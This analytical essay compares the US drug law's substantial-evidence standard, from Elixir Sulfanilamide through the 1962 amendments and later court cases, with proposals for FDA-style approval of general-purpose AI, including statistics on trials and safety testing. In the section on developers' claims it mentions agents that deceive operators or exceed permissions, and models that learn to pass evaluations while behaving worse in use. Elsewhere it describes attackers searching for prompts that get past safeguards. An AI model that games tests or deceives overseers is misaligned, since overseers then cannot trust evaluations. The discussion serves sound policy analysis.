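# The drug law's "substantial evidence" standard as a model for deciding when a general-purpose AI system may be deployed

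## What the drug law requires and why it is compared with AI

In the United States a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must show that the drug is safe and, separately, that it works. The evidence that it works must meet the "substantial evidence" standard, which Congress wrote into law in 1962 and which in practice means controlled clinical trials. No US law requires similar approval before the release of a general-purpose AI system, which is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance, such as a chatbot. Since 2023 several prominent AI scientists have argued for such a law, usually naming the FDA as the model. How well the model fits depends a good deal on whether one means the safety requirement or the effectiveness requirement.

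### Two disasters and two laws

Before 1938 a drug company did not have to test a drug before selling it. Federal officials could act against little more than adulterated or falsely labelled medicines. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had until then given mostly as tablets or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical relative of antifreeze. He had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody at the company had checked whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the remaining bottles of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" was that the product was misnamed, because an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

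Congress responded with the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, which became law on 25 June 1938. It required the seller of a new drug to file an application with evidence that the drug was safe. This was a weak check, because if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects, typically missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 children worldwide. An American company had applied to sell the drug in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety data were inadequate and repeatedly returned it as incomplete, which restarted the review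 period each time. The drug never went on general sale in the country. Newspapers reported the story in July 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

The thalidomide scandal supplied the votes for a reform that was largely about a different problem. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. The requirement that a drug be effective came from a Senate investigation of the drug industry that Estes Kefauver, chairman of the antitrust subcommittee, had opened in December 1959. In April 1961, months before the makers of thalidomide withdrew it, Kefauver introduced the bill that grew into the amendments. James Eastland, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, described one of their main features to the Senate as a rule that a new drug be shown "effective, as well as safe", before it went on sale.

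The amendments also ended the rule that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days. Congress inserted three words, "an approval of," into the central prohibition of the 1938 law, so a company now needed the FDA to approve its application.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Lawyers use "substantial evidence" in many fields, usually as a lenient test that requires only enough evidence that a reasonable person might accept the conclusion. The drug law defines the phrase more narrowly in section 355(d) of Title 21 of the US Code. Nearly every phrase in the long, one-sentence definition limits the evidence a company may rely on.

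The definition first requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Letters from satisfied physicians do not qualify, however many there are. A control is the comparison group or condition that shows what would have happened without the drug. Patients often get better on their own, or feel better because they have taken a pill, and hopeful doctors tend to see improvement. A controlled study separates the drug's effect from all of this. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, lists the features such a study should have.

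For decades, the FDA interpreted the plural "investigations" in the definition to mean at least two trials, although the number two does not appear there. The only number in the definition is "one", in a sentence that Congress added in 1997 to let the agency accept a single trial together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, the FDA announced this option as its default.

The investigators must be experts "qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. The test for their results is whether "it could fairly and responsibly be concluded by such experts" that the drug works. The word "could" means that a competent person, reasoning honestly from controlled studies, must be able to reach that conclusion, but the conclusion need not be certain and not all experts need to agree.

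The experts must be able to conclude that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". So the company chooses which effect it has to show. It does not have to show that the drug is better than those already on sale, or that the effect is large, although a small effect may cause it trouble later in the process.

Finally, the drug must have the effect under the conditions of use given in its labelling. The label of a US drug is a long technical document that names the disease, the patients, the dose and the way of taking it. The specific use the FDA approves is called the drug's indication. A company that proves its drug lowers blood pressure in adults may not, on that evidence, sell it for migraine in children. Tying proof to the label makes the company's task finite, because it has to prove one stated effect, in one stated group of people, at a stated dose.

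### Safety has a test of its own

Substantial evidence is the standard for a drug's effectiveness, but a drug must also be shown to be safe before it can be marketed. Kefauver told the Senate that the new showing of effectiveness came "in addition to proof of safety". In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA calls a finding of substantial evidence "necessary but not sufficient" for approval.

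The wording for safety is quite different. The grounds on which the agency may turn a drug down appear in the regulation 21 CFR 314.125, the FDA's *Refusal to approve an application*. Lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness is one of them. Three others concern safety:

- The company's investigations do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe for the labelled use.
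- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or they fail to show that it is safe.
- There is too little information to determine whether it is safe.

These clauses don't mention a controlled trial, a number of studies or a claimed effect. The safety requirement is looser than the effectiveness requirement because it leaves open what the tests should be, but it is also stricter because it calls for "all methods reasonably applicable." Those methods include animal studies, laboratory toxicology, dose-finding and the side effects that doctors record during the effectiveness trials, and the list grows whenever scientists invent a better method. It is therefore harder to say when a company has finished looking for harm than when it has finished proving effectiveness.

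The regulation also covers drugs whose testing has not settled whether they are safe or dangerous. These drugs stay off the market, whereas most consumer products with the same uncertainty stay on sale until somebody proves harm. The burden of proof, the rule that determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing, therefore lies with the drug's maker. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the evidence is inconclusive, without showing that the drug is dangerous. It can also refuse if the company leaves out a report of a study it sponsored and does not explain why. This matters because the company usually knows far more about its product than the agency does.

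The FDA showed how heavy this burden is when it applied the 1962 standard to drugs that were already on sale. The Upjohn Company had sold Panalba, a fixed combination of two antibiotics, since 1957. A National Academy of Sciences panel found no adequate and well-controlled studies supporting Panalba or its sister products, and the FDA ordered them off the market. Upjohn went to court. *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (Phillips, 1970) summarizes the company's argument that experience had already established the drugs' effectiveness: 23,000 physicians prescribed Panalba regularly, and patients had received more than 750 million doses. Upjohn also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA had the unanimous opinion of thirty experts that the drugs were ineffective as combinations. The appeals court sided with the agency and agreed that it could refuse Upjohn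 a full evidentiary hearing. Upjohn lost because it could not produce a proper trial showing that Panalba worked, and the FDA did not need trial evidence that the drug had failed.

The same case shows that whether a drug's risks are acceptable depends on the evidence of its benefits. One of Panalba's two ingredients, novobiocin, often caused rashes and liver disorders. The FDA let novobiocin stay on the market by itself as a second-choice drug against staphylococcus infections, with a very restrictive label. But it banned the combination, which contained only half the usual dose of novobiocin, because it had no good evidence that the combination offered any benefit to weigh against the risk.

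The FDA notes in its 2026 draft that all drugs have adverse effects, and that a drug is judged safe in drug law if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Many cancer drugs, for example, are legal even though they are poisonous. Taken literally, then, people who want AI companies to prove their systems safe "the way drug companies do" are asking them to weigh benefit against risk in a stated use, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

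### What AI developers claim when they call a system safe

Most current general-purpose AI systems are built around a large language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it further by rewarding some responses over others, so that it is useful and declines certain requests. The same system may draft contracts and debug software, and many systems now also act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nobody writes a list of indications for such a product, because it is sold as having no fixed set of uses.

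Its developer can still make definite claims about its safety, and they come in three main kinds, which call for different evidence.

One claim is that the system cannot do the dangerous thing. A developer might say that its model gives a person without training no real help in making a biological weapon. If that is true, it hardly matters who uses the model or what they ask for. But this is a negative claim, and testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model have shown only that they failed with the time and techniques they had. The drug law's phrase about all reasonably applicable methods fits rather well here, because the value of the result depends on how hard people tried and how many different approaches they used.

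As models become more capable, developers find it harder to claim that a model can't do something dangerous. They claim instead that refusals, filters and monitoring will stop anyone who tries to make it do so. Of the claims developers make, this one looks most like a drug maker's claim of effectiveness. A safeguard's maker can state its purpose beforehand, and testers can compare what attackers achieve with and without it, so one could imagine an adequate and well-controlled study of a filter. But attackers will adapt to a safeguard on purpose, while a disease adapts to a drug only slowly and without intent.

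The remaining claim is that the system does not misbehave of its own accord, without a malicious user. An agent might deceive its operators, exceed its permissions or work around a restriction because doing so helps it finish a task. Drug trials offer little guidance on this because a model, unlike a pill, might behave differently when it is being tested. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, raised the problem in an October 2026 interview. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of the interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he is concerned that a sufficiently clever system could learn from its training how to pass evaluations, and so look safer in tests than it is in use.

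Two of these claims assert that something will not happen, so they correspond to the drug law's safety requirement, for which the law prescribes no method. Only the claim about safeguards fits the definition of substantial evidence well. The standard could still be useful for the other two, because requiring a comparison, qualified judges and a claim stated in advance could make almost any kind of test more rigorous. But this standard, the most famous part of the drug law, was written to judge whether a drug works, and most AI safety arguments address a different question.

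### Who has asked for an FDA for AI

The proposal reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called for a federal agency that could examine systems before release, monitor them afterwards and recall faulty ones. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, Marcus proposed "a safety review like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*.

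The written answers Marcus sent the senators in June, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), are more precise and remain one of the fuller sketches of the idea. Marcus suggested "something analogous to clinical trials for new medicines" for large-scale deployments. The company would have to submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. The process would weigh risks against benefits, and audits would continue after release. The proposal closely resembles the drug system, including its light rules for early research, but it has no counterpart to the definition in section 355(d). Marcus described who should judge the evidence and when, but not what kind of evidence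 should satisfy them. In a later talk in Seattle, reported by GeekWire, Marcus reserved the FDA-like process for a new form of AI "that has considerable risks", so someone would have to decide before the review which systems those are.

In testimony broadcast by PBS, another witness at the 2023 hearing, OpenAI head Sam Altman, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Unlike a drug approval, which is granted to one product on the evidence for it, such a licence would cover the developer's work and depend on its compliance with standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a new agency was necessary and preferred to build on existing ones, perhaps with licences for some systems.

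In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman also defends releasing imperfect systems step by step while they are still fairly weak, a practice that conflicts with the drug model. He argues that this gives people and institutions time to find the systems' limits and work out what rules they need, and that building something very powerful in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. The drug law rests on the view that a company can learn enough from a few thousand volunteers to decide about millions of patients, whereas Altman's view was that much of what people need to know about AI emerges only in general use. If he is right, strictly requiring proof before release would prevent developers from gathering some of the evidence needed for that proof. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, since rare side effects often appear only after approval. They responded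 by monitoring drugs after approval while still requiring proof beforehand.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, examined how the FDA changed the drug business. It considered the question of whether AI needs its own FDA too crude to produce useful answers. Drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, the institute argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this account, the 1962 law's main product was information, because companies could not sell drugs without running controlled trials. The same pressure might make AI systems less opaque. This is probably the best reason to take the comparison seriously, and it holds even if AI resembles drugs in no other respect. But the regulator would have to be able to name tests worth running, since poor tests would give companies a reason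 to produce a great deal of poor evidence.

In June 2024, at a conference in Toronto, Hinton said governments should force AI companies to run safety experiments, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*. By October 2026 he was proposing that AI companies, like drug companies, get approval before they sell a product. He told Nayeema Raza, host of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, that a company must convince the FDA before it can market a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars. He thought AI should face at least that much. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), IT之家's report on the episode, also includes what Hinton called a guess, that perhaps a year or two remained before matters became much worse.

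The idea had come up at a closed briefing for senators that Hinton had recently attended, and 虎嗅网 reports that he did not mean it as a way to halt AI. He compared regulation to a steering wheel, not a brake. A week after the podcast, Hinton was in the news again because he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were among some 400 scientists calling for an international AI regulator. Their open letter also pressed for companies to make AI breaches public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

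Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, asked what approval would require under the podcast proposal. The billion-dollar figure is a less helpful guide than it sounds, because a large share of what a drug company spends to satisfy the FDA goes to the big late-stage trials that establish whether the drug works, though those trials also collect much of the safety data. Hinton wants AI companies to prove safety. The drug law places the burden of proof on the company and requires every reasonable test of safety, but it offers no standard test design that an AI company could copy.

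## What two trials guard against, in numbers

A drug trial can come out well by luck. Suppose a company picks half of a group of patients at random, gives them an inert product, and gives the rest a dummy pill. Now and then, the half given the product will do a good deal better by chance. Statisticians can work out how often chance alone produces a gap of a given size, so investigators fix a threshold beforehand and call the trial positive only if the gap exceeds it. By convention, they set the threshold so that an inert product passes one time in 40. This chance, 0.025, is the trial's "one-sided" false-positive rate, meaning that it counts only flukes in the product's favour.

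If the company must run the trial twice and the trials are independent, meaning a fluke in one doesn't make a fluke in the other more likely, the chance that an inert product passes both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give the same figures per 10,000 inert products: 250 pass one trial and 6 pass two.

### What a positive result is worth

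A regulator with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the product works. That depends on the prior probability, which is the share of products entering trials that work, and on the trial's power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. The table shows the results for 10,000 products in trials with 90% power.

| Share of products that work | Trials required | Working products that pass | Inert products that pass | Chance that a product that passes works |
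|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one | 4,500 | 125 | 97.3% |
| 50% | two | 4,050 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 10% | one | 900 | 225 | 80% |
| 10% | two | 810 | 6 | 99.3% |
| 1% | one | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| 1% | two | 81 | 6 | 93% |

If one product in ten works, a regulator who accepts a single trial is wrong about one approval in five. A second trial prevents nearly all of those mistakes, but it also rejects 90 working products that passed the first. If only one product in a hundred works, most products that pass a single trial do not work, even though the trial is just as strict.

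In its 2026 draft, the FDA says it may want a stricter threshold than the usual 0.025 for a single trial when scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism, because the prior is then low and the usual threshold may let through too many false positives. The top row of the table roughly matches the FDA's case for its one-trial default, which is that companies now often have good biological reasons to expect an effect before they start.

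Nobody knows which row applies to AI systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives the lack of base rates as one reason AI researchers can't calculate risk the way aerospace engineers do. A regulator could still set a false-positive rate for a test of an AI system, but could not say what share of the systems that passed were safe.

### Trials that fail together

If luck were the only danger, one big trial would be better than two smaller ones. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* (Zhan, Kunz and Stallard, 2022) compares two trials, each tested at the 0.025 significance level, with a single analysis of all the same patients at 0.000625. An inert drug is equally unlikely to pass either way. But if a drug works equally well in everyone and each trial has 90% power, it passes both trials 81% of the time and the single analysis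 about 91% of the time.

If the drug works in one trial's population and does nothing in the other's, a strong result in the first can carry the pooled average over the threshold. The two-trial rule still requires the drug to pass in the group where it does nothing. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) shows that its chance of approval is therefore at most 0.025. That is 40 times the figure of 0.000625, which applies only if the drug is useless in both groups.

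The 0.000625 figure also assumes that the trials are independent, but two trials with the same design may share a flaw. Suppose a drug has side effects that tell patients which group they are in, and the trial measures how far they can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they got the drug may try harder, and a second trial of the same design will reproduce the error. If one inert product in 100 benefits from a flaw like this and passes every time, about 106 inert products in 10,000 will pass two trials, instead of 6. A third or fourth trial of the same design would screen out the few that passed by chance, but not the 100 that passed because of the flaw. The FDA's draft accordingly says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

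Tests of AI models can share flaws too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The change in format, along with the change in scoring it required, moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on some benchmarks. Two laboratories that both used the multiple-choice version might get similar results that were both far from accurate.

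The two-trial figure also assumes that the company runs only two trials. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* quotes a legal analysis saying that a company could in theory keep running trials until it had two positive ones. With ten attempts, a product with no effect has a 2.5% chance of getting at least two positives, so requiring a second positive trial no longer adds protection. With a hundred attempts, the chance is 72%. Expense limits how many trials drug companies run. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one pivotal trial, the kind on which approval mainly rests, at $30 million to $150 million. An AI developer can rerun an automated test a hundred times for very little money, so a rule that counted positive results would have to make developers report every run.

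### When the hoped-for result is "no difference"

A company testing whether its product is safe usually hopes to find no difference between the groups, and the easiest way to find none is to run a small, sloppy study. This incentive is the reverse of the one in a trial of whether a drug works, where the company hopes to find a difference.

If 10% of people suffer some harm without the product and 20% suffer it with the product, a trial with 20 people in each arm would on average record two cases without the product and four with it. Such a trial would miss this doubling of the risk more than five times in six, and the investigators could then truthfully report "no significant difference". As *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out, cutting the number of participants makes such a result more likely without making the groups any more alike.

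Researchers often make this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, worry about the same error in studies of harmful uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's performance at a dangerous task. They argue that missing real uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should aim for at least 95% power. They also want researchers to follow up a non-significant result, such as the main finding of a 2026 laboratory trial with 153 biology novices, with a test designed to show that any effect is small.

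A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof back on the company that wants to sell the product. The investigators first choose a margin, the largest worsening they are prepared to tolerate. They then assume that the product is worse by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. To check this, they calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, requires the entire interval to lie on the right side of the margin. A small study gives a wide interval, which will probably cross the margin, and the company then fails the test.

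For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the baseline rate, d is the margin, 1.96 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.025, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power if the product in fact makes no difference. With a 10% baseline, ruling out a 10-point rise takes about 190 people per arm. Ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 760, because halving the margin quadruples the study. Ruling out a 1-point rise would take about 19,000.

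Medical researchers often accept fairly wide margins. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among the 58 trials that stated it as a difference in percentages. A margin that wide may be reasonable when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one. It is much less obviously reasonable for the share of novices who can complete a step towards a biological weapon, and no formula will determine what margin would be reasonable there.

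Gringras gives an AI example of the difference between the two kinds of test. The study fixed an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance, then checked whether wrapping a model in ReAct, a common software framework for agents, changed its safety scores. Across the experiment's 60,112 scored responses, ReAct lowered the average score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant, so a test for a difference alone would have made it look like a safety problem, but it was small enough for the scores to count as equivalent.

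Some kinds of carelessness help a product pass a non-inferiority test. The FDA's draft warns that two drugs may look equally good in a trial because neither worked in it. Similarly, if volunteers in an uplift study barely use the AI system, or the task is too hard for everyone, the groups will look alike even if the system is dangerous. Investigators can guard against this by including a condition that ought to produce a difference, such as help from a human expert, and checking that it does.

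*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety cases built on the claim that a system is "at least as safe as" some comparator, with non-inferiority margins. If developers compare each new model with the last one and allow a 5-point margin every time, safety could decline a lot over ten releases without any model failing its test.

### Counting clean tests

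Many AI safety tests have no control group. Testers send a model a set of prompts and count how often it does something harmful. If it never does, they can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be.

Call the failure rate p. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

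(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think their risk was zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, its failure rate is at most 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. This result is useful for common failures but weak for rare ones, since a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

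To bound a failure rate at one in a million, testers need to run 3 million tests without a failure. If people then use the system a billion times a day, that rate still means 1,000 failures a day. That would be acceptable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were working recipes for nerve gas.

In aviation, the usual counterexample, designers work to a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours, but nobody has measured that rate by flying. Doing so would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe by the rule of three, or more than 300,000 years of nonstop flight for one aircraft. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* explains that the figure is a target for the safety argument. Engineers support it with what they know about how parts fail and how backups take over, but AI researchers have no comparable list of the ways a model can fail.

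Even 3 million prompts may provide less evidence than 3 million independent ones would. Benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction for this clustering, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

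### Twenty hazards at once

A drug has one indication at a time, but a general-purpose AI system could be dangerous in many ways. Suppose a regulator lists 20 hazards, sets a separate test for each with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and requires the system to pass them all. A system that is dangerous in one of these ways would have to pass the test for that hazard by luck, so its chance of passing every test is at most 2.5%, however long the list is.

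A regulator doesn't need to tighten the threshold for each test when the system must pass all of them. Statisticians tighten it when any one success is enough, because each added test is then another chance for a false positive. A company that tried an inert drug on 20 independent endpoints and needed only one positive result would succeed 40% of the time.

If each test has 90% power, meaning that a safe system passes it 90% of the time, then a safe system passes all 20 independent tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The regulator would reject about seven out of eight safe systems. To bring the overall pass rate back to 90%, each test would need about 99.5% power, which would nearly double its size. With a 10% baseline and a 10-point margin, the 20 tests would need almost 15,000 people in total. More safe systems would pass, and the tests could be smaller, if systems that do well on one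 test tend to do well on the others, but nobody should assume that in advance.

A developer whose system has failed one test out of 20 will ask to repeat it, and will often be right that the failure was bad luck. But each repeat gives a dangerous system another 2.5% chance of passing. After ten attempts, its chance of having passed at least once is 22%.

All of this protects only against hazards on the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses hazards missing from the list by adapting a 1950s method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a species nobody has recorded yet. The adapted method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system will bring a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks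 it before deciding to stop testing.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. If no failures had turned up, the rule of three would have given the same bound after about 30 sessions. The method also counts every new kind of failure equally, whether it is a broken file or a catastrophe. Li and colleagues say that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

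### Attackers don't sample at random

The rule of three assumes that each use of the system is like a random draw, with the same chance of failure as in the tests. That may be close enough for ordinary users if the testers chose realistic prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts that make the system fail.

Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who tries a million different prompts at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can use a program to try them. A skilled attacker will do better than random, because each refusal gives a hint about what to try next. Anyone who finds a prompt that works reliably can post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it is then close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. Li and colleagues call the statistical problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from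 one draw to the next, because past results then contain no information about future ones.

Testers can respond by imitating the attackers, which is called red-teaming. Kaur points out that the unit of evidence is then the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. But that trial can be strong evidence. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time, a single campaign that fails to break the model divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

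But to know that the red team succeeds 90% of the time, someone has to test the team on models already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a success rate. The rate would also apply only to that team, with its skills and few weeks of access, whereas attackers after release can take as long as they like.

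## What sixty years of the drug standard show

In principle, requiring two positive trials keeps nearly every inert drug off the market. In 1962, though, companies were already selling thousands of drugs that they had never had to prove effective. Congress told the FDA to review those drugs too, so the agency first applied the new standard on a large scale to products that doctors already knew and trusted.

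### Four thousand drugs already on sale

Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA let 9,457 drug applications take effect after judging only safety. The 1962 law gave the makers of the roughly 4,000 drugs still on the market two years to collect evidence of effectiveness. The FDA then hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge that evidence, in what became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. The academy set up expert panels, each covering a class of drugs, and companies could send them their best data. The panels reviewed about 16,500 label claims one by one.

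Justice William O. Douglas reported the results in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). The panels found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims and judged only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for every use their makers claimed.

Some of the 70% of claims that failed may have been true, because a claim also failed if nobody had tested it properly. The panels rated some claims "possibly effective", and the FDA gave the companies making them time to produce better data. Still, as with Panalba, years of prescribing had not produced evidence that satisfied a panel of specialists. An AI developer who cites millions of satisfied users as proof that a system works is relying on much the same kind of experience.

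The FDA also had to deal with thousands of "me-too" drugs, which companies had put on sale without an application because each was identical or similar to a drug that already had one. By 1969 there were an estimated five of these for every drug with an application. The FDA announced in January 1968 that it would apply the panels' findings to the copies too. An AI regulator would face a similar problem, since developers often make many variants of one model by training it further. But a copied drug usually has the same active ingredient as the original, so a finding about one is a good guide to the other. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, so a regulator could not safely assume that a variant behaves like the original model.

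### Thirty-one studies and a quarter of an inch

Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. Before 1962 the FDA had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but the old law required the agency to allow the drug's sale. When the review came, Hynson sent the panel a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample letter from a satisfied doctor. The panel was not persuaded, and the FDA refused the company a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval.

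By then the agency had issued regulations that spelled out what an adequate and well-controlled study needed, including a written plan, steps to limit bias and a comparison with a control. A company with no evidence of this kind could not get a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this rule. Douglas reasoned that the FDA could never remove all the ineffective drugs from the market if it had to hold a hearing for every doubtful one, and that Congress had regarded doctors' impressions as treacherous, "no matter how fervently held". Hynson won a hearing because most of the justices thought its evidence just sufficient for one, but the FDA still withdrew Lutrexin in 1976.

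A harder case involved several firms that sold enzyme tablets meant to reduce swelling after injuries, operations and childbirth. They gave the FDA 31 studies and testimony from experts who had concluded that the tablets worked. The FDA's commissioner rejected all 31 studies in a 585-page opinion, giving at least two reasons for each. In 16 of them, the investigators had not properly recorded the other medicines patients were taking, such as painkillers, so nobody could tell which treatment had helped.

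The companies argued that the law left the decision to "such experts", so the commissioner had to accept their experts' conclusions. Sloviter (1986), writing for the appeals court in *Warner-Lambert Company v. Margaret M. Heckler*, rejected this argument. The court read the mention of experts as a description of how good the studies must be, with the commissioner deciding whether they are good enough.

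One of the 31 studies involved women recovering from childbirth. The investigators made 240 comparisons between the drug and control groups, and six favoured the drug, all of them in subgroups such as the 20 women under 21. At the usual one-sided threshold of 0.025, six of 240 comparisons would, on average, favour an inert drug by chance. In a study of hand surgery, the drug reduced swelling by a statistically significant amount, but the largest difference was about a quarter of an inch, which an expert called "therapeutically trivial". The court agreed that the FDA could require an effect that matters to patients, although the statute doesn't say how large an effect must be.

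AI developers can produce far more than 31 test results and divide them into far more than 240 comparisons. The commissioner could dismiss many studies because the FDA had published a list of requirements and didn't count any study that missed even one of them. Without such a list, an AI regulator would have to weigh one group of experts against another, roughly as the enzyme companies wanted the FDA to do.

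However, the FDA took a long time to win. It found most of the enzyme claims unsupported in 1970, proposed to withdraw approval in 1975 and held the hearing in 1980. The commissioner ruled in 1985, then suspended the order during the appeal. The companies therefore kept their approvals until 1986, 24 years after the law changed, even though they bore the burden of proof throughout. An AI developer would probably have replaced a model many times before a case like that ended. This is a strong practical argument for asking for evidence before release, when the company wants a quick decision.

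### How one trial became normal

The court in the enzyme case left open the possibility that a single excellent study could be enough in exceptional cases, according to an analysis for the regulatory news service AgencyIQ (Conti, 2024, *In marked shift, the FDA is increasingly tolerant of single pivotal trials*). Congress made that option explicit in 1997, and researchers have since counted how often the FDA uses it.

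The best-known count, published by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014, covers the 188 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012 for 206 indications. A single pivotal trial supported 36.8% of the indications, according to RAPS's *Almost half of all new drug approvals in 2018*. About 45% of approvals relied on surrogate endpoints such as laboratory tests, according to The Scientist's *Inconsistent Evidence*.

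Some of the same researchers later covered a longer period in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020), which compared three periods between 1995 and 2017. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) examined drugs approved in 2020, and *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence* (Conti, 2025) examined those approved in 2023 and 2024.

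| Approved in | Approvals counted | Share resting on one trial | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 124 indications | 19.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2005–2007 | 63 indications | 39.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2005–2012 | 206 indications | 36.8% | Downing and colleagues |
| 2015–2017 | 106 indications | 47.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2020 | 49 drugs | 57.1% | Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues |
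| 2023 | 55 drugs | 64% | Conti |
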